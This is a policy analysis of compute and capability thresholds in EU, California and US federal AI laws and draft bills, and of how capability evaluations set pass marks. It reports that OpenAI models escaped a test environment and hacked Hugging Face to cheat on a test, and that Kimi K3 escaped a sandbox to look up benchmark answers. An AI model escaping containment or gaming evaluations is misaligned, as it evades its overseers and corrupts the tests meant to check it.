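The Commission had also received technical advice from Erben and colleagues, whose study for its research service recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the rule to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with a review twice a year.

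In February 2026 an internal Commission note set out which follow-up rules to the AI Act it would write first. The priorities included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission lowered the priority of the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, as Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) also reported. It was unclear whether this meant no decision that year. Putting the threshold review ahead of the criteria is awkward, because designation is how the Commission can reach a dangerous model below the threshold, and the EU will rely on it more if the threshold rises.

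In April the European Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, despite requests from experts and governments. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. The Commission's guide for providers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review". The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in the version in force in late July.

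The Commission began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026 with the old number still in place. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model and, in extreme cases, order it off the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

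Three weeks later the AI Office, the Commission department in charge of these rules, sent providers its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of the providers, writes that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Being above 10^25 FLOP therefore already has practical consequences while the Commission reconsiders the number. The AI Board, where the member states coordinate, met on 18 November. Uuk (2026) describes the meeting's agenda in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* and mentions no decision on the threshold.

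### Who would leave at 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP ends around mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Another 22 models might belong on it. Eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate because Epoch AI inferred from their performance and their developers' resources only that they were above 10^25. The table sorts the list by developer.

| Developer | Models listed | Estimate of 10^26 or less | Estimate above 10^26 | No estimate |
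|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Google | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta, Inflection AI, Mistral and Zhipu | 2 each | 2 each | 0 | 0 |
| Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco | 1 each | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 23 | 2 | 8 |

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove at least 23 of the 33 models and leave eight of the 12 developers with no model above it. Only Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is clearly above 10^26. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

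France and Germany argued for a higher number on behalf of local firms, yet only two of the 23 models are European. Sixteen are American, four are Chinese and one comes from the Saudi oil company Aramco. The benefit is even more uneven across companies. Anthropic would still need its testers and security staff for its largest models, so exempting four smaller ones would save it fairly little. Mistral, Meta and Huawei would leave the strictest tier altogether.

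### How long a new number would last

Published forecasts of how many models will exceed the compute thresholds vary widely, though all show fast growth. Erben and colleagues projected between 25 and 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP, for dates up to August 2026. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. For the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten models by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. It counted only notable models and left out fine-tuned versions.

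Epoch AI's projection assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, or tenfold in 18 months. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would therefore give the Commission about a year and a half. The new threshold could cover about as many models in 2030 as the present one is likely to cover at the end of 2028.

Erben and colleagues considered a threshold that moves automatically, set for instance at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest run before Grok-3 came out in February 2025 was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. One company's model would therefore have raised the threshold ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25, and GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 would have fallen below it. Developers could not plan around such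 jumps, and a leading company might reveal or conceal a large run to move the threshold. Erben and colleagues lean instead towards continuous assessment by a permanent body with its own technical staff. That body would publish likely future values, because a training run takes two to six months and developers need to know which rules will apply when it ends.

### Staff, costs and the models left behind

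The evaluation unit that has to examine these models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With 10 to 20 models to cover, the unit could assign two to four people to each, but with Kumar and Manning's 103 to 306 models, each person would have to cover three to eight. A regulator stretched that thin may miss the most dangerous model among many ordinary ones.

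This argument is strong, but it is partly about budgets, and the governments that want a higher threshold could also pay for more staff. Even if nobody in Brussels examines a model above the threshold, its provider still has to test it and report accidents, which brings some protection. How much depends on whether providers do what they claim. In the autumn of 2026, a group of civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They called for the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute, Uuk reports.

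Supporters of a higher threshold also argue that the world adapts, for instance when companies fix the software flaws that a model could find. To test this, Erben and colleagues suggest treating the threshold as too low if evaluations of covered models keep finding little risk. This test depends on evaluation results, and the Commission has had its full powers only since August 2026.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP is harder to defend now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than that. Those models would escape the presumption of systemic risk. Erben and colleagues based their recommendation on the assumption, which they called uncertain, that developers were increasing compute faster than algorithms were improving. That assumption no longer seems safe for at least one leading company.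 Erben and colleagues foresaw that a burst of progress in algorithms might force the threshold down, and suggested that a rule could then apply only to models developed after a certain date, to avoid covering old ones. They warned that this would complicate the law.

Raising the number matters more because the Commission cannot easily designate a dangerous model that falls below it. Article 51 allows designation only if a model's capabilities or impact match those of the leading models, which the Commission judges by criteria in an annex to the Act. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen stays dangerous after much better models appear, but it no longer matches the leading ones. The Commission could perhaps still designate it for its "impact", a word broad enough to include a large number of users, but that does not obviously cover a little-used model in the wrong hands.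 A threshold that rises with the frontier therefore fits the Act's wording, which compares models with one another, but is less suited to this kind of danger.

One compromise would keep cheap duties such as notification at 10^25 FLOP and move the expensive ones up to 10^26. The Commission would still be notified of the smaller models, and Mistral would avoid most of the cost. A delegated act can change the threshold but not the duties attached to it, so this compromise would probably need the full legislative process, which the Commission has tried to avoid for the threshold.

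Companies with older models have a particular interest in when the Commission changes the threshold. According to the Commission's FAQ, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into line with the Act. These include nearly all the models on Epoch AI's list that Europeans could use. If the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26 FLOP before the 2027 deadline, most of them will never have to meet the stricter duties.

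## Setting and revising the number in the United States

The 10^26 FLOP threshold has lasted in the United States because lawmakers kept copying it. President Biden put it in an executive order in 2023, and it has since appeared in two California bills and the main AI safety bill before Congress, each with its own duties and financial conditions. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has also stayed the same, because the Commission has not used its power to change it. Since June 2026 Anthropic has campaigned for the United States to use the EU's figure, and critics accuse the company of wanting a threshold that would hold back its smaller competitors.

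### The executive order and SB 1047

Under the executive order of October 2023, companies that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the Department of Commerce how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both figures were placeholders that the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace and keep up to date. The department had proposed a reporting rule but not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

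The biological threshold in Biden's order, which covered small specialised models that a single compute threshold misses, was not kept. SB 53 and the bill in Congress apply only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so neither would cover a drug-design tool like MegaSyn, however dangerous it became.

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener put the 10^26 FLOP threshold into SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so the cost test was stricter and the effective threshold was about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If prices have kept falling at the rate they cite, $100 million would now buy about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall well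 outside the bill's scope.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, so the agency could have responded to changing circumstances. It would also have placed heavy duties on developers, including safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

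Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold and exempts many developers above it from the main duties because of their revenue. Judged by his objection to the earlier bill, SB 53 has the worse threshold, but it is easier to defend as a whole because its duties cost much less to meet.

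### How amendments narrowed SB 53

An early amendment to SB 53 added a revenue condition of $100 million a year, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained as a way to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, describes further changes that the bill's supporters accepted to address their opponents' concerns.

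| Before the changes | After the changes | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier duties above $100 million in annual revenue | Heavier duties above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue between the two |
| The Attorney General can adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation | The Department of Technology sends the Legislature recommendations once a year | Developers that a wider definition would have covered |
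| Independent audits from 2030 | No required audits | Large developers |
| Some incidents count even if nobody is hurt | Several kinds count only if they cause harm | Developers whose models have near misses |
| Maximum penalty of $10 million | Maximum penalty of $1 million | Developers that break the law |
| Public risk assessments of models used inside the company | Confidential summaries for the state's emergency office | Developers that keep their strongest models to themselves |
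| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Protection for certain employees only | Developers that contract out safety work |

In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, the reporter Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Even after these changes, the committee listed two industry groups as opposed and three more as opposed unless the bill changed again, though it noted that some might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the bill.

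The new revenue threshold helps few companies that are small by ordinary standards. SB 53 applies only to developers with a training run above 10^26 FLOP, and on the price trend that Heim and Koessler cite, such a run cost about $47 million in September 2025. For a developer with $100 million in revenue, a $5 million safety programme would add about a tenth to the cost of one such run. The added cost is significant, but a company that can raise $47 million can probably raise another $5 million.

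Removing the Attorney General's power to change the number by regulation matters more, because the number goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability still halves every nine months, a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP when Newsom signed the law now needs about 3 × 10^25. The Legislature now has to pass a new law to update the number, which gives companies another chance to lobby.

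California's Department of Technology must send its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (SB 53) sets out what it must consider. The definitions should apply to models "at the frontier" and, for the heavier duties, to well-resourced developers. The department must also prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. It must align with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow. Nearly all of this favours compute and revenue as measures, and a number that rises with the leading models. The Act gives the department little encouragement to ask whether a model behind the frontier is still dangerous, although it may be, according to the statute's findings. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, counts the choice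 of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

New York and Illinois followed California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The New York legislature's original bill, the RAISE Act, went further by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought its scope close to California's, with a $500 million revenue threshold. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days.

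### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-source AI models. The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

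California officials said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recounts. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, so the company itself is well within the law. But SB 53 has a separate threshold for incidents, which recognises four kinds:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (its trained parameters), and this causes death or injury;
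- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm, where "catastrophic" means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A model that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anybody can easily fall outside all four kinds. It might fit the last, but only if officials also judged that it raised the risk of a catastrophe. The 2025 amendments added the requirement of harm, so the gap came from bargaining over the bill, not from an oversight. Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho's newspaper that Newsom should have accepted the original one.

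In August, a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI asked California for a tougher law. It wanted the state to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. OpenAI had just made such changes itself, at what it described as "great cost and delays to frontier research", so the requirements would add little to its own costs. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that competitors may be less able to absorb them. The rule may still be a good one, and the Hugging Face incident is decent evidence for it, since the models did the damage before OpenAI had released them.

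Newsom ordered a review in September and published its recommendations in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of leaving them to write their own, and independent testers should check models through training, development and release. The review also recommends wider incident reporting and state powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. Two state laws that Newsom had recently signed set up a system of auditors, but Moses notes that they do not require any developer to hire one.

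"All AI companies" is a much wider group than SB 53 covers. If legislators take the phrase literally, they will have to decide which standards a ten-person firm can meet. Otherwise, they will again have to choose a threshold.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after reports of the Hugging Face hack. Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and, like SB 53, includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then sorts developers by their own and their affiliates' revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

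| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | any | any | Publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | above $50 million | at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for an annual independent audit |
| Very large | above $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed verifier that assesses the company's safety on a continuing basis |

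The large tier's spending condition is easier to meet than the one in Anthropic's proposal. It requires $1 billion over three years, an average of $333 million a year, while Anthropic's test requires more than $1 billion a year. The revenue condition, about $17 million a year on average, excludes only companies with very low sales. But a company must meet both conditions, so a newcomer that has spent $3 billion and sold nothing stays in the lowest tier. Under Anthropic's proposal, spending alone would satisfy the financial test.

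Like SB 53, the bill requires incident reports, but it counts loss of control of a frontier model as an incident even if nobody is hurt. If the models that hacked Hugging Face took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, OpenAI would have had to report the escape under the bill.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The threshold for "catastrophic" is essentially California's. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding by the Secretary. The company could ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

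The clause on updating the thresholds has received less attention but may matter more. It would let a new under secretary for AI security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The under secretary would have to set each threshold where it best separates developers whose work presents catastrophic risk from those whose work does not, taking account of more efficient algorithms and chips. If the under secretary concluded that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for dangerous models to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, they could still only raise the compute threshold or leave it unchanged in the review required every two years.

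Biden's order, SB 1047 and the early version of SB 53 all let an official adjust the scope in either direction as technology changed. Under the FRONTIER Act, only Congress could lower a threshold that was too high. This protects companies from a regulator who keeps widening the law, which is a reasonable fear, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. States could not fill the gap either, because the July text bars them from imposing new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on frontier developers.

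Trahan outlined a revised bill in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a federal floor, a minimum that states could presumably build on, and reports that it adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. The original bill is in committee in the House (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic proposed its 10^25 FLOP threshold in June, together with the financial test on AI revenue and research spending. It then turned the proposal into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than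 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, answered that the company had taken this risk threshold directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. The figures do come from California's SB 53, where they determine which risks a company must assess and which incidents it must report. In Anthropic's draft, they also limit when the government may act. If officials expected a model to help someone kill 30 people, SB 53 would not require a report on the risk, and the draft would not let the Commerce Department block the model.

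The FRONTIER Act also sets the limit at 50 deaths, so that number does not make the draft weaker. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) identifies two differences. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model, and the company can then contest the order. Under the draft, Commerce would first have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

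The second difference is that the FRONTIER Act requires the government to license evaluators and check their independence from the industry, whereas the draft lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The draft also overrides state laws on frontier AI, and Calvin thinks it would make it harder than it is today for a court to restrict a model. Hashim, however, thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

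Cimino promised to rewrite the language on state laws. He defended the court's role because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, rejects Cimino's comparison with workplace safety and chemical hazards because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

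Anthropic's draft nevertheless has a lower compute threshold than the FRONTIER Act. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. None of those would be frontier models under the FRONTIER Act, and the Secretary's emergency power would not reach them. Most of them would probably count as frontier models by Anthropic's compute threshold. Safety advocates who prefer the FRONTIER Act for its powers should therefore want it to have a lower threshold, or at least to let the under secretary lower it.

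### Who would pay for a threshold of 10^25

Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. David Sacks argues that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP does this by imposing costs that leading laboratories can absorb and start-ups can't. In October he told his followers that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if Congress limited them to "true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appealed for federal legislation at the end of November, Sacks said that 10^25 was about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models, according to EconoTimes.

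Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied with the figures for its 2026 models. If most of them used no more than 10^26 FLOP, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would extend it to Anthropic's own products and cost the company more than most other companies.

The two claims concern different competitors. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety programme costs $5 million a year and each covered model adds $500,000.

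| Company (invented) | Annual revenue | Models from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | Models above 10^26 | Cost at a 10^26 threshold | Cost at a 10^25 threshold | Increase as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient leader | $30 billion | 6 | 2 | $6 million | $9 million | 0.01% |
| Leader with larger models | $30 billion | 0 | 8 | $9 million | $9 million | none |
| Mid-sized company | $600 million | 1 | 0 | none | $5.5 million | 0.9% |
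| Start-up, compute test only | $50 million | 1 | 0 | none | $5.5 million | 11% |
| Start-up, with Anthropic's financial test | $50 million | 1 | 0 | none | none | none |

McCandlish is right about Anthropic's nearest rivals. Under the lower threshold, the efficient leader pays $3 million more and the leader with larger models pays nothing more. A company trying to burden its main rivals would not choose a number that exempts none of its own models and adds nothing to its rivals' costs. The $3 million is trivial for the efficient leader, which is large and already has a safety programme. But the mid-sized company has to start one, and its increase is about 90 times as large in proportion to revenue.

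Sacks is right about start-ups only if the law uses compute alone. With the financial test, the start-up in the last row pays nothing. Most of the companies that the lower threshold would add are not start-ups. On Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which ends around mid-2025, eight developers have no model above 10^26. Five are Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco. The other three, Mistral, Zhipu and Inflection AI, are much smaller, and whether the rule covered them would depend on their revenue and research spending.

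Sacks's prediction that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley becomes more plausible as chips get cheaper and more companies pass $500 million in AI revenue in a growing market. Congress could raise the financial conditions as the market grows and keep the compute threshold where it is, because raising that threshold would exclude efficient models.

His comparison with leading models is less persuasive. A threshold near 10^27 FLOP would exempt most of the 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. If the compute needed for a given capability has kept halving every nine months, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order in 2023 now takes about 6 × 10^24, so a 10^25 threshold today is looser in terms of capability than 10^26 was then.

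Capture can also work through the duties a law imposes. A company may accept a threshold that covers all its models if the law requires little of it, keeps the government from acting quickly and prevents states from doing more. Anthropic's draft does each of these to some degree. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's judgement that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. In November, critics of Anthropic published a statement accusing it of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The draft's blocking procedure and self-certified evaluators support that accusation better than its threshold does. Legislators could adopt the threshold without the procedure.

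### California's AB 1 and SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that follow the November review and in places go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, examines both in detail and endorses them. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would rewrite SB 53. It would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, place evaluators inside companies, strengthen enforcement and give the state emergency shutdown power. Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that recorded the narrowing of SB 53 in 2025. Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office lost its power to adjust the law's scope in the same amendments, is a co-sponsor of AB 1.

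The lower threshold would cover a training run that now costs about $3 million. If AB 1 keeps SB 53's revenue condition, a start-up with such a model would mainly have to publish a short report and tell the state about serious incidents. If the new duties instead apply to every developer above 10^25 FLOP, Sacks's objection would be strong, because a resident evaluator might cost a small company more than the training run.

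California Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can use for recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* says large developers would also publish monthly reports, subject to independent checks, on how they divide their compute between reducing risk, research and serving customers.

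A rule covering the top five laboratories needs no updating when algorithms improve or chips get cheaper, and it keeps the regulator's caseload constant. But it exempts the sixth laboratory, however dangerous its models are. Ranking laboratories by how fast they improve has the same weakness as GWP*, which scores methane mainly by how its emissions have changed. A laboratory far ahead of the others but improving slowly could drop off the list, much as a long-established herd adds little to a country's methane score, while a newcomer far behind but improving quickly could join it. Speed is a sensible measure for a law meant to slow the pace of development, but it would be a poor basis for duties that depend on what a model can already do.

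Mowshowitz expects the usual complaint that the bills are regulatory capture. He answers that their meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is largely correct for SB 27. Suppose the cap on research into more capable AI is 30% of a laboratory's chips. A covered laboratory with 200,000 chips can use 60,000 for this research, while an uncovered one with 100,000 chips can use 80,000, until it moves fast enough to become one of the five covered laboratories.

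Among the five, however, a cap on shares of compute preserves the existing ranking. A laboratory with a million chips may use 300,000 for this research, five times as many as a laboratory with 200,000 chips can, and the smaller one can't catch up by devoting more of its chips. Some employees of these companies support the bills anyway, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, likes AB 1 but worries about caps on shares of compute.

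Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature starting in January to carry out the review's recommendations, Hashim and colleagues report. A California law normally takes effect the following January, and Moses notes that a faster start requires a two-thirds vote or another special route. Congress could pass the FRONTIER Act first. The July version would bar California from adding the new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties in AB 1, and would keep the national threshold at 10^26 FLOP until the under secretary raised it.

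## Using capability tests as the threshold

Compute thresholds in Europe and the United States become less effective as developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer operations. A capability threshold instead bases duties on what a model can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. It could cover a drug-design tool like MegaSyn, which no practical compute threshold would reach, and exempt a large model that turns out to be harmless.

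To set a capability threshold, lawmakers have to decide which ability is dangerous, which test measures it, how hard testers must try to get the model's best performance, what score triggers the duties, and who runs the test. Each decision changes which developers the rule covers.

### Which ability and which test

The choice of ability determines which organisations bear the burden of regulation. A threshold for hacking ability mainly affects companies that sell coding models, because finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as fixing one. A threshold for biological ability also affects the small firms and universities that build specialised biology tools. A threshold for automating AI research would cover only a few leading laboratories.

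Most dangerous abilities are also useful. Moonshot, a Beijing company that releases open-weight models, argues that such models help organisations find weaknesses in their own software, including old systems that are rarely checked (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). If a hacking threshold discourages developers from releasing these models, some defenders, as well as attackers, lose a tool.

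Two tests of the same ability can give different results. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far the model gets towards taking control of the target. Zero Energy, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a simulated company network that follows many good security practices and has no planted weaknesses. A model that is very good at exploiting browser flaws may fail to find its way through a network, so a law that names one test favours developers whose models are weak at that task.

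Good tests take a long time to build and can become obsolete quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the Zero Energy cyber range with the security firm SpecterOps. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 runs. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A test that every leading model passes can still trigger duties, but it no longer distinguishes between those models.

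Models can also find the answers to public tests. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Testers can keep their questions secret, but then a small developer can't check in advance whether its model will cross the threshold, while a company whose models the government tests regularly has a better idea of what to expect.

Climate negotiators could rely on the IPCC to publish agreed values for methane. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) found no established body that forms a scientific consensus on AI policy. Without an agreed standard, whoever pays for a test has a great deal of influence over what counts as dangerous. The paper proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, take on the job. It acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry money, which is a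 problem for a body that would help decide whose models are dangerous. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC.

### Getting the model's best performance

A model's score depends on how much time, money and help the testers give it. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve Zero Energy. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and $429, and succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures. A developer that tests its own model can therefore get a lower score by spending less on the test.

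AISI plots how far models get in a simulated attack called The Last Ones against the number of tokens they use, up to 100 million. Tillman (2026), writing for the research group Forethought, argues that the growing use of compute at test time has probably sped up AI progress and strains evaluations. A criminal gang or a government may spend far more on one attack than a tester spends on one run, so a law that uses capability tests should set a minimum budget for them. Large companies could easily afford this, and lawmakers could cover the cost for small ones.

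Testers also have to decide whether to switch off a model's safeguards, such as its refusals to help with an attack. Developers of closed models, which run on the company's own servers, benefit if the law requires testing with safeguards on, because they can block dangerous requests and monitor users. Open-weight developers benefit much less, since anyone who downloads the model can try to remove its safeguards. Testing without safeguards measures the ability itself, but a threshold based on those results also covers closed models whose dangerous skills the public can't easily use.

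A reasonable compromise is to test models without safeguards, then reduce the duties of developers whose safeguards are good. Most of the burden then falls on open-weight developers, because they can't offer the same protection. The choice is political as well as technical, because the best open-weight models come from China and many start-ups depend on them.

### Setting the pass mark

OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Testers still have to turn words such as "many" and "well-defended" into a score.

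In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular ran several tests on GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The table adds AISI's results and applies an invented pass mark of 50% to GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra at a 50% pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy tasks | 14% | 63% | covered |
| FrontierCyber, medium tasks | 15% | 30% | not covered |
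| FrontierCyber, hard tasks | 17% | 39% | not covered |
| FrontierCyber, elite tasks | 0% | 0% | not covered |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | covered |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of finished runs | covered |

The same model passes some tests every time and others never. GPT-6 Astra also did better on tasks labeled hard than on those labeled medium, so the labels are a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. A legislator who writes "50% on hard tasks" into a law might think the standard is strict without knowing which models it would cover.

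The law also has to specify whether a model's average or its best attempt counts. In a test called The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A law that covers models averaging at least 20 steps would exempt Kimi K3, but a law that covers any model that completes the attack once would include it.

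If the best attempt counts, the number of attempts matters as well. A model that succeeds with probability p in each attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^n of succeeding at least once in n attempts. For p = 10%, this is 27% with three attempts, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty. A developer of such a model would want a law that requires only three attempts.

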